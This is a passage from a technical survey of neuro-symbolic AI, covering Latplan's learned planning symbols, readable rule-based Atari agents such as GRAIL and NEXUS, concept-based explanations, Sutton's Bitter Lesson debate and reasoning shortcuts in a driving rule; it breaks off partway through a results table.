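where *z* is the current bit, *m* rescales it, and *e* is a number that the network has learned for that bit and that action. If *e* is large and positive, the bit ends up as 1 whatever it was before. If it is large and negative, the bit ends up as 0, and if it is near zero, the bit stays the same. These three cases are what a PDDL effect can express. An earlier network had no such restriction, and translating it into PDDL produced files too large for modern planners.

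The program learns preconditions by running the same mechanism backwards. It predicts the bits before a move from the action and the bits after the move.

### Training through bits

A bit that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope, so gradient descent can't correct the weights behind it. Latplan gets around this with the *Binary Concrete* relaxation, which replaces the jump with a smooth curve during training:

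*z* = sigmoid((*l* + *n*) / *τ*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here *l* is the network's score for the bit and *n* is random noise, calculated as log *u* − log(1 − *u*) from a random number *u* between 0 and 1. The *temperature* *τ* controls how steep the curve is. The slope is

d*z*/d*l* = *z*(1 − *z*) / *τ*,

which is positive as long as *z* is strictly between 0 and 1. The following table shows a bit with a score of 1.5, for two values of the noise.

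| Noise | Score plus noise | *z* at *τ* = 5 | Slope | *z* at *τ* = 0.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.98 | 0.035 |
| −2.5 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.12 | 0.210 |

At the higher temperature, the bit is close to 0.5 either way. At the lower one, it is nearly 0 or 1, but a small change in the score still changes *z*, so the network can learn. Asai and colleagues gradually lower the temperature from 5 to 0.5.

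After training, the program drops the noise and sets the bit to 1 if its score is positive and to 0 otherwise. Rounding the output of an ordinary autoencoder wouldn't work as well, because the part that rebuilds the picture would never have been trained on values near 0 and 1.

### Bits that flip

A planner treats two states as the same only if every bit matches. Suppose a code has 36 bits, as in the 2017 version, and small differences between pictures flip each bit independently 1% of the time. The chance that a picture gets the usual code for its state is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. With 300 bits, the largest size in the 2021 experiments, the chance would be about 5%.

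The planner may then search the same arrangement of tiles several times under different codes. Worse, it can miss a route that exists, because an action may apply to one code for an arrangement but not to another. The rebuilt pictures don't reveal the problem, because the network learns to ignore bits that carry no information. Asai and colleagues call this the *symbol stability problem*.

Spare bits are the main cause. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, including those that can't be reached from each other, so 19 bits would be enough in principle. But finding the right number of bits for a new puzzle takes a lot of trial and error, and a network with too few bits can't rebuild the pictures.

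Asai and colleagues instead changed the *prior*, the distribution that training pulls each bit towards when the picture gives no reason to do otherwise. If *q* is the probability that a bit is 1 and *ε* is the same probability under the prior, the penalty is

*q* log(*q*/*ε*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *ε*)).

This is smallest when *q* = *ε*. The usual prior is a fair coin, Bernoulli(0.5), which pulls a useless bit towards *q* = 0.5. The score is then 0, which is the threshold, so a tiny change in the picture can flip the bit. A Bernoulli(0.1) prior pulls the bit towards *q* = 0.1 and a score of about −2.2, so it reliably stays at 0. A bit needed to rebuild the picture can still become 1, because leaving it at 0 would increase the reconstruction error by more than the penalty.

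### Results on puzzles

Asai and Fukunaga gave the 2017 version 20,000 pairs of pictures for each puzzle, about 2% of the possible moves. They used 8-puzzles made from handwritten digits and from two photographs, and LightsOut, a grid of lights in which pressing one light switches it and its neighbours on or off. They also distorted the LightsOut pictures with a swirl to show that the method doesn't depend on square tiles. They made each problem by taking 7 or 14 random steps from the goal, and gave the program three minutes to solve it.

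| Puzzle | Solved out of 100, 7 steps | Solved out of 100, 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, digits | 72 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, photo of a mandrill | 100 | 9 |
| 8-puzzle, photo of a spider | 94 | 29 |
| LightsOut | 100 | 59 |
| LightsOut with a swirl | 96 | 75 |

The failures were timeouts. This version learned its actions as neural networks instead of in PDDL, so the search had to run those networks repeatedly to find the possible next states.

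The 2021 version writes PDDL, so the search itself needs no neural network and can use the planner's standard estimates of the distance to the goal. These estimates were designed for models written by people, but they also reduced the amount of searching in the learned models. The new tests included a 15-puzzle, blocks world with four blocks, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Each set had 40 problems, and the planner had ten minutes for each. These are the results for the best of the four planner configurations:

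| Puzzle | Pairs of pictures | Plans found | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 5,000 | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 5,000 | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| 15-puzzle, photo | 20,000 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| LightsOut | 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with a swirl | 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Blocks world | 20,000 | 34 | 33 | Not measured |
| Sokoban | 20,000 | 40 | 39 | 38 |

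In total, Latplan produced valid plans for 256 of the 280 problems (91%). A version that guessed the preconditions from bits that never varied, instead of learning them, produced valid plans for only one blocks-world problem and 14 Sokoban problems.

The new prior helped less. With the final version, the planner solved 248 problems using the old prior, Bernoulli(0.5), and 256 using the new one, Bernoulli(0.1). When the researchers added noise to the start and goal pictures, it solved 236 and 238. The gain was larger with the guessed preconditions, where the total rose from 188 to 213 on clean pictures.

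The 91% is a favourable figure because the researchers chose the settings for each puzzle that gave the most valid plans. In two of the puzzles, the training data also covered a large share of the possible states. Blocks world and Sokoban had 40,000 training pictures each, but only 15,000 and 23,363 states respectively. LightsOut is better evidence of generalisation, since its five-by-five grid has more than 33 million states and the program was trained on at most 10,000 of them.

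Latplan did badly on a much smaller problem, the Towers of Hanoi with four disks and four pegs, which has only 256 valid states. Asai and colleagues suggest that rare features may be one reason. For example, the smallest disk seldom appears near the top of the picture, so the autoencoder has few examples of it there to learn from.

### Plans through impossible states

A plan can be valid in the learned PDDL file and still be impossible in the puzzle. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, by Takata and Fukunaga (2023), shows an 8-puzzle plan in which the seventh picture has two zeros and a smudge that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6. Some states in the learned model they tested had more than a hundred possible moves, while a real 8-puzzle state has at most four.

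To measure how much Latplan's performance depends on its settings, the researchers also trained it on the digit 8-puzzle with 60 combinations of settings and gave each trained model 20 problems. Only three combinations produced the shortest valid plan for all 20, and 26 produced no valid plans. Choosing a good combination requires a way to check plans against the real puzzle. The researchers had hand-written checkers, but someone who knew a new environment well enough to write one could probably build a better model than Latplan's.

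Their remedy is to make the planner avoid suspicious states. During the search, the program turns each state back into a picture and compares its mix of light and dark pixels with that of the goal picture. If *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the numbers of pixels in brightness band *i* for the goal and the state, one version of the score is

Σ (*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)² / *r*ᵢ.

Sliding a tile moves pixels but doesn't change how many are dark, so a valid state should score near zero, and the planner tries states with low scores first. In the Towers of Hanoi, this raised the number of valid plans from at most 2 out of 20 to between 15 and 20, depending on the search method. In the 15-puzzle, it raised the number from 15 to 20, but each problem took 8.3 hours on average. The method doesn't suit LightsOut, where every move changes the number of lit pixels.

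### Watching a plan without being able to question it

Anyone who knows the 8-puzzle can follow the pictures in Latplan's plans and spot the two zeros in an invalid plan without knowing anything about bits.

The reasons for the steps are much harder to understand. One could use the preconditions and effects in the PDDL file to trace the chain from an action to the goal, as in the three-block example, but it would only show that `a17` makes `z2` true and that a later action has `z2` as a precondition. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the bits don't necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise. An action in the learned blocks-world model also has about 42 preconditions on average, compared with two or three for the moves in the hand-written example, and the file lists 2,366 actions for four blocks.

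A user who wants to ask "why didn't you move the red block first?" has no way to say "red block". Because the model is in PDDL, a program like the one by Krarup and colleagues could force a particular action into the plan and show the result as pictures. But the user would first have to work out which of the 2,366 actions moves the red block from its current position.

The pictures can also hide part of what the planner is doing, because some of its bits may not show up in them. An action may wrongly change such a bit, and the planner may then add another action to change it back. A viewer would see an unnecessary step, or no change at all, without any explanation.

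### Giving the program the names

In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026), Kai Xi, Stephen Gould and Sylvie Thiébaux keep the meaning of the facts by having people supply the predicates. People also supply the objects and the names and parameters of the actions, but the program must learn the actions' preconditions and effects. Each training example is a sequence of states, with the first and last given as facts and the rest only as pictures. As with Latplan, nobody says which actions occurred.

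One network predicts the facts from each picture, another predicts the action between two states, and a third learns the action model. Their outputs can be consistent with one another but wrong. For example, picking up a block from the table looks much like lifting it off another block, so the networks can confuse the two actions and then learn facts and an action model that fit the error.

To prevent this, a separate solver periodically takes three or four sequences and looks for the facts, actions and action model that obey the rules of planning exactly while staying as close as possible to the networks' predictions. The networks then train on the solver's corrections. In all six tests, including blocks world with five blocks and an 8-puzzle, the program recovered the correct preconditions and effects.

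It can't tell apart the names of actions that have the same kinds of parameters, so it may give the name "pick up" to the rule for putting down. A person can notice this by reading the rule, because the facts in it have their intended names. The rules also apply to any number of objects, whereas Latplan needs retraining if someone adds a block. But the pictures are still artificial, made from handwritten characters or simple computer graphics, and the solver takes much longer as the sequences grow.

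### From puzzles to photographs

Latplan assumes that each picture shows everything that matters (full observability) and that an action always has the same result in the same state (determinism). It also needs training pictures sampled evenly from all possible states, which a puzzle generator can easily produce but a robot would find hard to collect. Asai and colleagues expect Latplan to fail if someone rotates the digits or writes them in a very different style.

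Like Latplan, *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) learns unnamed bits, but it learns them from real photographs, which are closer to what a robot sees. The photographs show a table on which five objects can go in seven places, with a plate, a bowl and a shelf always in view as distractions. The program also receives an identifier for each action, which shows when an action is repeated but not what it does.

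The method first trains a network to turn each photograph into a code from which it can predict the code after an action. The network doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, so it can ignore details that don't matter for the task. The codes and actions form a graph. A constraint solver then assigns bits to every node and preconditions and effects to every action, so that these rules reproduce all the moves in the graph. If an action never occurred at a node, the solver treats this as a sign that the action is impossible there, but it allows exceptions because the robot may not have tried it. Finally, a second network learns to predict the bits directly from photographs.

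From 3,000 photographed moves, the first stage produced 111 nodes for 71 distinct arrangements. The solver gave duplicate nodes the same bits, leaving exactly 71 states. The resulting plans reached the goal in every test, compared with 93.5% when the researchers searched the original graph directly. Latplan solved fewer problems in the same tests, even with the action identifiers. But Ajith and Chamzas compared their program with a 2020 version of Latplan, which lacked the learned preconditions that helped so much in 2021.

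They tested execution with a simulated robot arm at a similar table. The success rate fell as tasks got longer because the arm sometimes dropped or misplaced objects. The program could recover by taking a new picture and planning again if the object landed in one of the known places, but not if it landed between two of them, because the bits couldn't represent that position.

This is progress from puzzles, but the photographs all show the same few objects on one table, and a new object would require more data. Each identifier stands for a known robot action, such as picking up a certain object from a certain place, so an engineer can read the plan as a list of instructions. But the preconditions are still unnamed bits, 35 of them for the real table. That is also the number of ways to pair five objects with seven places, so some bits may well mean "this object is in that place", but someone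 would have to check them against the photographs.

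## Agents that play Atari games by readable rules

Rule-based agents for Atari video games start with named relations such as "left of", whereas Latplan finds its own symbols and nobody knows what they stand for. A person or a language model writes rules that use these relations, and training adjusts how much each rule counts or what each relation means in a particular game. Most of the agents in this section come from one group at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany.

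### From a frame to a move

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe the newest of these agents. It turns each frame of the game into a move in four steps:

1. The program lists the objects in the frame with their types and positions. An object detector could do this from the picture, but in the Atari tests the program reads them from the game's memory.
2. A small function for each predicate gives every relevant pair of objects a score between 0 and 1.
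3. Weighted rules combine these scores into a score for each action.
4. The agent picks an action, and training shifts the adjustable numbers towards choices that earned reward.

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child on the top platform. One of the rules tells her to go right if she is left of a ladder:

```
go_right(O1) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, ladder), left_of(O1, O2).
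```

Here is a simplified calculation with invented numbers. An Atari frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The kangaroo is at (40, 150), and there is a ladder on the same platform at (120, 150). The function for `left_of` receives the distance between them as a share of the frame:

((40 − 120)/160, (150 − 150)/210) = (−0.5, 0).

Suppose it returns 0.9. The types of the objects are certain, so those two conditions score 1. A common way to score "and" is to multiply, which gives 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the rule has a weight of 0.8, "go right" scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

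We can add a second ladder at (20, 100), on the platform above, and a mirror-image rule that sends the kangaroo left if she is right of a ladder. She is right of this ladder in the ordinary sense, so "go left" would also score 0.72 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either direction. Because she can't reach that ladder from where she is, a function suited to Kangaroo should return something like 0.05, which lowers the score for "go left" to 0.04. If the agent chooses actions in proportion to their scores, it then goes right 95% of the time.

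The rules use the `left_of` score of 0.9 directly instead of rounding it to "true", so they can be trained by gradient descent. Because the rule's weight is 0.8, a small rise in the `left_of` score raises the rule's score by 0.8 times as much, and training on rewards can therefore correct both the weight and the function that computes `left_of`. The drawback is that readers have to accept conditions that are 90% true instead of simply true or false.

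### Where the objects and predicates come from

NUDGE (2023) uses weighted rules like the one above. SCoBots (2024) uses a decision tree that compares object positions, and INSIGHT (2024) uses a formula to score each action. BlendRL (2025) combines rules with a neural network, and GRAIL adds learned predicates to BlendRL. The neural agent in the last column uses PPO, a standard training method.

| System | Source of the objects | Who defines the predicates | Game | Score | Neural agent |
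|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | The game's own data | People | Seaquest | 47 | 915 |
| | | | Kangaroo | 1,522 | 550 |
| SCoBots | The game's own data | People | Seaquest | 1,055 | 915 |
| | | | Kangaroo | 2,777 | 550 |
| INSIGHT | A learned detector | Nobody; the formulas use coordinates | Pong and others | Not in these tests | |
| BlendRL | The game's own data | People | Seaquest | 2,139 | 915 |
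| | | | Kangaroo | 1,956 | 550 |
| GRAIL | The game's own data | A language model, then training | Seaquest, no enemies | 981 | 453 |
| | | | Kangaroo, no enemies | 3,625 | 1,045 |

The scores for NUDGE, SCoBots and BlendRL come from Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. They copied the SCoBots scores from earlier publications, and they trained the neural agent on lists of objects instead of images, which may have affected its performance. Scores depend heavily on the setup. For example, BlendRL scores 2,139 in Seaquest in their paper, but 4,706 in the tests by Shindo and colleagues.

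Only INSIGHT has to find the objects in the picture. The others get exact positions from the game, so we can learn almost nothing about perception from their scores. Emunds and colleagues tested how much this matters by hiding 10% of the objects and adding random errors of about three pixels to the positions. In Seaquest, every agent trained without these errors did much worse when they were introduced, but Emunds and colleagues' own agents lost little if they had also trained with them. In Kangaroo, the errors did little harm and sometimes helped. The test was fairly gentle, because a hidden object kept its last known position instead of vanishing.

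### Learning what "left of" means

GRAIL begins with a language model, which writes a short Python function for each relation. This captures the general meaning of "left of" but not the layout of the game. The agent has its own function for each relation, a neural network with about 2,300 weights. During training, the program compares the two functions at 2,401 positions and penalises differences. The total error is

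*L* = *L*<sub>play</sub> + (1 − *γt*/*T*) × *c* × *L*<sub>align</sub>,

where *L*<sub>play</sub> is the usual error from playing the game and *L*<sub>align</sub> measures the disagreement with the language model. The number *c* sets the strength of the penalty, *t*/*T* is the share of training completed, and *γ* determines how far the penalty fades.

The researchers first trained the rules in games without enemies and rewarded only major achievements, such as reaching the child. These are the average scores:

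| How the agent gets its relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| People write the functions | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o writes them | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude writes them | 910 | 559 |
| The agent learns them from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, guided by GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, guided by Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| No rules (neural agent) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the language model's guidance and its own experience. In Seaquest, reward alone was almost enough.

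The learned relations differ from everyday ones. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean to the left of a flag and slightly before it, which is where a skier has to start turning. In Kangaroo, the agent reached its goal more often as its relations moved away from the language model's versions. These changes improve the score but make the rules harder to interpret, because a reader who sees `left_of` assumes the ordinary meaning. Some relations were also faulty. In some runs, "left of the ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because the reward there was so high.

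For the full games, GRAIL freezes these relations and, like BlendRL, mixes the rules with a neural network that sees the image:

*π* = *β* × *π*<sub>network</sub> + (1 − *β*) × *π*<sub>rules</sub>.

Here *π* is the probability of each action and *β* is the network's share of control. If the rules give "go right" a probability of 95%, the network gives it 20%, and *β* is 0.8, the agent goes right only 35% of the time, and the rule doesn't explain what it does the other 65%. In Kangaroo, a separate set of readable rules switches control to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close. A reader can therefore tell when the network controls the agent, but not the reasons for its actions.

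In the full version of Kangaroo, GRAIL had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL, which uses hand-written relations. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to rescue six divers before its oxygen runs out, BlendRL scored the most points but never completed a rescue, while GRAIL averaged about one.

### Rules that choose skills

NUDGE needs 16 rules for Seaquest because it has to account for every movement, such as going up towards a diver or down to avoid a missile. Emunds and colleagues shorten the list by having the rules choose between skills, each of which is a neural network with its own reward. Their agent, NEXUS, goes through these rules at every step:

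1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

In a more flexible version, the rules only exclude unsuitable skills and a network chooses from the rest. In a third, the network chooses from all the skills without rules. The researchers trained all three on the normal games, then also tested them with every threat removed.

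| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, no threats | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (neural) | 915 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| PQN (neural) | 1,361 | 0 | 950 | 339 |
| NEXUS, network chooses | 2,101 | 0 | 1,889 | 551 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the choice | 2,186 | 2,483 | 909 | 675 |
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 449 |

In the normal games, the rules made little difference to the score in Seaquest and seem to have lowered it in Kangaroo. The separate skills probably account for most of the improvement over PPO and PQN in Seaquest. An ordinary network did much worse when the researchers combined the skills' rewards into one.

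The neural agents had learned to earn points in Seaquest mainly by shooting, so they scored nothing once the game changed and there was nothing to shoot. The rules still sent the submarine to rescue divers. But readable policies don't always have this advantage. SCoBots, which uses a readable decision tree, scored zero in both games without threats.

### Do more rules mean less understanding?

Emunds and colleagues measure the readability of a set of rules by counting its conditions and the average number a reader would check, going through the rules in order, before finding the rule that applies. NUDGE's 16 rules for Seaquest contain 46 conditions and take an average of 23.6 checks. The four rules of NEXUS contain four conditions and take an average of three checks.

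This comparison probably understates how hard NUDGE is to understand, because its rules have weights and several can apply at once. It also makes NEXUS look simpler than it is by leaving out the neural skills. The rules can explain why the submarine is heading for the surface, but not why it has just turned left. The researchers acknowledge this limit and have not yet tested whether people understand the agent better.

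Their appendix also prints policies for Pong, a table tennis game. The SCoBots tree has dozens of nested comparisons. One subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, which has no obvious meaning, and another leads to the action "right" whether it is true or false. INSIGHT's formula for one of its two "up" actions has 20 terms, such as 0.52 times the product of two earlier positions of the agent's paddle.

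Even so, that formula suggests that the agent relies mostly on the opponent's paddle. Ten of the terms involve the paddle and only two involve the ball, both with small coefficients. Shindo and colleagues say this shortcut is common among neural agents in Pong, but finding it in an ordinary network would take experiments.

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) reviewed 191 studies that combine neural networks with symbols. They graded each by whether a person can read the information passed between the neural and symbolic parts and follow the decision.

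| Explainability | Studies |
|---|---|
| Low | 74 |
| Medium-low | 110 |
| Medium | 3 |
| Medium-high | 1 |
| High | 3 |

96% of the studies are in the lowest two groups. The only one rated medium-high is an agent for text-based games, whose observations are already words. The reviewers graded each design by their own judgement, without accounting for the number of rules. A system with ten thousand clear rules could therefore still get the top grade, although nobody could keep them all in mind.

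### What people still supply

GRAIL learns what its relations mean, but it is given the objects, the list of relations and a set of rules written by a language model. For NEXUS, GPT-4o read the game's manual and proposed skills, rewards and rules, and the researchers then set distances, reordered priorities and rebalanced rewards. In the crafting game Crafter, the researchers wrote the skills' rewards themselves.

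*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and supplies every rule of the game, so the network only has to learn to recognise things in pictures. One rule is that if the agent moves right and no wall is in the way, it will be in the next cell. Nobody labels what is in the pictures, so the network learns this from the rules and a few facts about each whole game, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

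The rules remain separate from the network, so a user can change them without retraining it, as the researchers did with a door that opens and closes at every step. They report that their method recognizes much more accurately than a purely neural model. But they tested it on two small grid worlds with fully known, predictable rules, and writing out all the rules of an Atari game would take much more work.

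Rules can also help with training and then disappear. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use rules from small grid puzzles to guide a neural agent in larger ones. One such rule tells the agent to pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door. In a follow-up, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, multiply the probability of each recommended action by

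1 + *λε*,

then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number *λ* is the trust placed in the rules, and *ε* falls to zero during training. In the hardest key puzzle, only this method came close to the best possible result. The finished agent chooses its actions without the rules, so they explain how it learned but not what it does now. In both studies, people supply the predicates and a way to read them from the game.

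### Explaining an agent in the user's own words

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) leave the agent unchanged and build symbols from the user's own concepts. The user names concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "next to the skull", and the program trains a classifier for each one on examples of states where the concept is true and states where it is false. The user can then propose a different plan and ask why the agent didn't follow it.

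In one example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. Walking left fails in a simulator, but the program has to find the reason in the user's vocabulary. It starts with every concept that is false at the point of failure. It then samples nearby states in which walking left works and drops any concept that is false in one of them, since a precondition would have to be true in all of them. This leaves "no skull on the left". If no concept remains, the program reports that the user's concepts can't explain the failure.

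A concept can also survive by chance, especially if it is nearly always true. Suppose the classifiers make no mistakes and the program starts with even odds that a concept is a precondition. If the concept is normally true in a share *p* of states and turns out to be true in all *n* samples, the probability that it is a precondition is

1 / (1 + *pⁿ*).

After ten samples, the confidence is 99.9% for a concept that is true half the time, but only 53% for one that is true 99% of the time. The researchers' own calculation also allows for classifier errors. In their tests, the program always found the right concept, but it was only 51% confident about a very common one.

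The program can also generate an explanation of why an alternative's cost is too high. For an "attack" action that the researchers added to the game, the explanation is that using it with a skull on the left has a cost of at least 500, while the agent's whole plan has a cost of 20.

The explanations were tested on 100 graduate students. In one experiment, 19 out of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition over one that only pointed out the failed action. For explanations about costs, 16 out of 20 preferred the one that used concepts over a list of each step's cost.

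The remaining 60 students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After each illegal move, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the picture that an AI agent would focus on. The researchers excluded 12 people who didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

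| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but they are not very surprising, because the written explanation contained the rule people needed, while people shown the map had to work it out from a highlighted area. As with Madumal and colleagues' causal graph for StarCraft, the result shows that people learned the game, not that they understood an agent.

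The method works with any agent whose world the program can simulate, without reducing the agent's performance. People still have to supply the concepts and examples. For one Sokoban game, six students suggested 25 concepts, and the researchers wrote scripts to generate examples.

### Sutton's argument and the neuro-symbolic reply

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against building knowledge into AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers repeatedly build in human knowledge, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off. Search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computing power, eventually overtake these systems. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

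Some supporters of neuro-symbolic methods accept part of this. Asim Munawar, who directs a neuro-symbolic program at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that attempts to encode all human knowledge by hand had failed.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". They argue that neural networks need too much data, make it hard to add expert knowledge, can't be guaranteed to respect constraints, and often fail when the world differs from their training. They consider combining networks with explicit reasoning the most promising remedy, though not sufficient on its own. One of their main examples is AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine.

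That example doesn't really count against Sutton, because a deduction engine is a form of search, which he recommends. He objects to hand-built knowledge, not symbols. Belle and Marcus also define their field so broadly that it may include a language model that runs Python code, which makes their prediction hard to test against his.

The Atari results are a narrower test, and they support Sutton on whether predicates should be learned or written by hand. GRAIL's learned relations nearly matched the hand-written ones in the simplified games. GRAIL needed guidance to do this in Kangaroo, but the guidance came from a language model, itself a product of large-scale learning. The neural agents in these comparisons are also weak baselines. DeepMind's Agent57, a neural agent with no hand-written rules, beat the human benchmark in all 57 standard Atari games in 2020.

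Belle and Marcus have better support for their claim about changed environments. In Seaquest without threats, NEXUS scored 9,417 when rules chose its skills and zero when a network chose them, although the skills had the same rewards in both versions. In the normal version of Kangaroo, the kangaroo got an average of 84% of the way up when rules chose the skills, compared with 71% when the network chose and 33% for PPO. In both games, the rules included a goal that the points didn't adequately reward. This took only four lines in Seaquest, far less hand-built knowledge than Sutton had in mind.

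## A driving rule learned from images, and symbols that mean the wrong thing

Most of the Atari agents got object positions from the game itself, but a car has to recognise a red light in a camera image. People may label each image with only the right decision, not what the image shows. Training can then give the symbol "red light" the wrong meaning without causing any wrong decisions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on this problem, uses a simplified driving rule as its main example: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise go.

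### Training on decisions alone

A neural network looks at a dashcam image and gives each symbol a probability. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a decision. DeepProbLog, a widely studied system of this kind, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that lead to a decision. If *r* is the probability of a red light and *p* is the probability of a pedestrian, then

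*P*(stop) = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

With *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The formula is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the network through the rule, as with the weighted rules of the Atari agents. If the right decision was to stop, training pushes the 0.92 towards 1.

But a network that assigns the same image a probability of 0.2 for a red light and 0.9 for a pedestrian also arrives at 0.92. The label is just "stop", so the training data doesn't favour either network.

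### Twenty-seven ways to make the right decision

The two symbols allow four situations. If the network predicts the same symbols for every image of a given situation, it maps each true situation to one of the four, which it can do in 4⁴ = 256 ways.

| True situation | Predictions that give the right decision | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
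| Pedestrian only | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that always give the right decision. One of them also gets every symbol right. The other 26 are *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the symbols satisfy the rule but don't have their intended meanings. More images of the same four situations can't eliminate these shortcuts, because all 27 maps already give the right decision in those situations.

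One of the shortcuts predicts "red light only" whenever the car should stop. It works until someone reuses the symbols in a different rule. The tutorial's example is a rule for an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| True situation | Predicted symbols | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes |
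| Red light only | Red light only | Stops | Goes |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops | Goes (wrong) |
| Both | Red light only | Stops | Goes (wrong) |

Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight would avoid this but make it stop at a red light with nobody in the road. Only four, including the correct map, work for both the car and the ambulance.

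The same shortcut makes the car's explanations misleading. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the program records a red light as the reason. That reason accurately describes how the program decided, but not what was on the road.

### A formal definition

Write *g* for the true symbols, *α*(*g*) for the symbols that the network predicts, and *β* for the rule that turns symbols into a decision. A map *α* is a reasoning shortcut if

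*α*(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one *g*, but *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts therefore depends on which situations the training data includes. If pedestrians never appear without a red light, the network can predict anything for "pedestrian only", and the number of maps rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. With some of the new maps, the car would drive into a pedestrian even under the original rule.

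If the data covers every situation and the network can learn any map, the count has a simple form. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show that the number of maps with perfect decisions is

∏ *n*ᵧ^*n*ᵧ,

where *n*ᵧ is the number of situations that lead to decision *y*. For the stop rule, this is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. The number grows very quickly when many situations lead to the same decision.

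The formula counts only maps with a definite prediction for each situation. A network can also split its confidence, for example giving "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a 50% chance each whenever a pedestrian appears. Any split between these two still leads to stopping, so there are infinitely many mixed shortcuts.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

A network could still learn the correct map by chance. To see how often this happens, Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained networks on two small tasks whose data included every combination of symbols. They kept 30 nearly perfect networks for each of three neuro-symbolic systems.

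One task was to determine whether the sum of three bits was odd or even. All 90 networks learned the wrong bits, even though they received the correct ones as input. The other task was to add two handwritten digits. Between 83% and 100% of the networks learned a shortcut, depending on the system.

Shortcuts can also cause failures when the rule stays the same. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues trained networks to add digits from 0 to 4 but showed them only certain pairs. The networks got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. They got almost no sums right on pairs they hadn't seen.

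The tutorial describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. An agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. If its network swaps the two names, the agent still earns the same reward. The swap does no harm until somebody gives the agent a new task that involves only the gem.

### Real driving images

BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images in which people labelled the safe actions and the reasons for them. There are four actions (go forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 symbols, such as "green light", "road clear" and "obstacle on the left". The training set has about 16,000 images. With the rules that Marconato and colleagues wrote for this data, the number of maps that give perfect decisions has 904 digits.

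They used DeepProbLog because it was the only system they studied that guarantees the rules are followed. A pretrained object detector first processed each image, and a smaller network then predicted the symbols. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both false alarms and misses.

| Training method | Decisions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, with labels for decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
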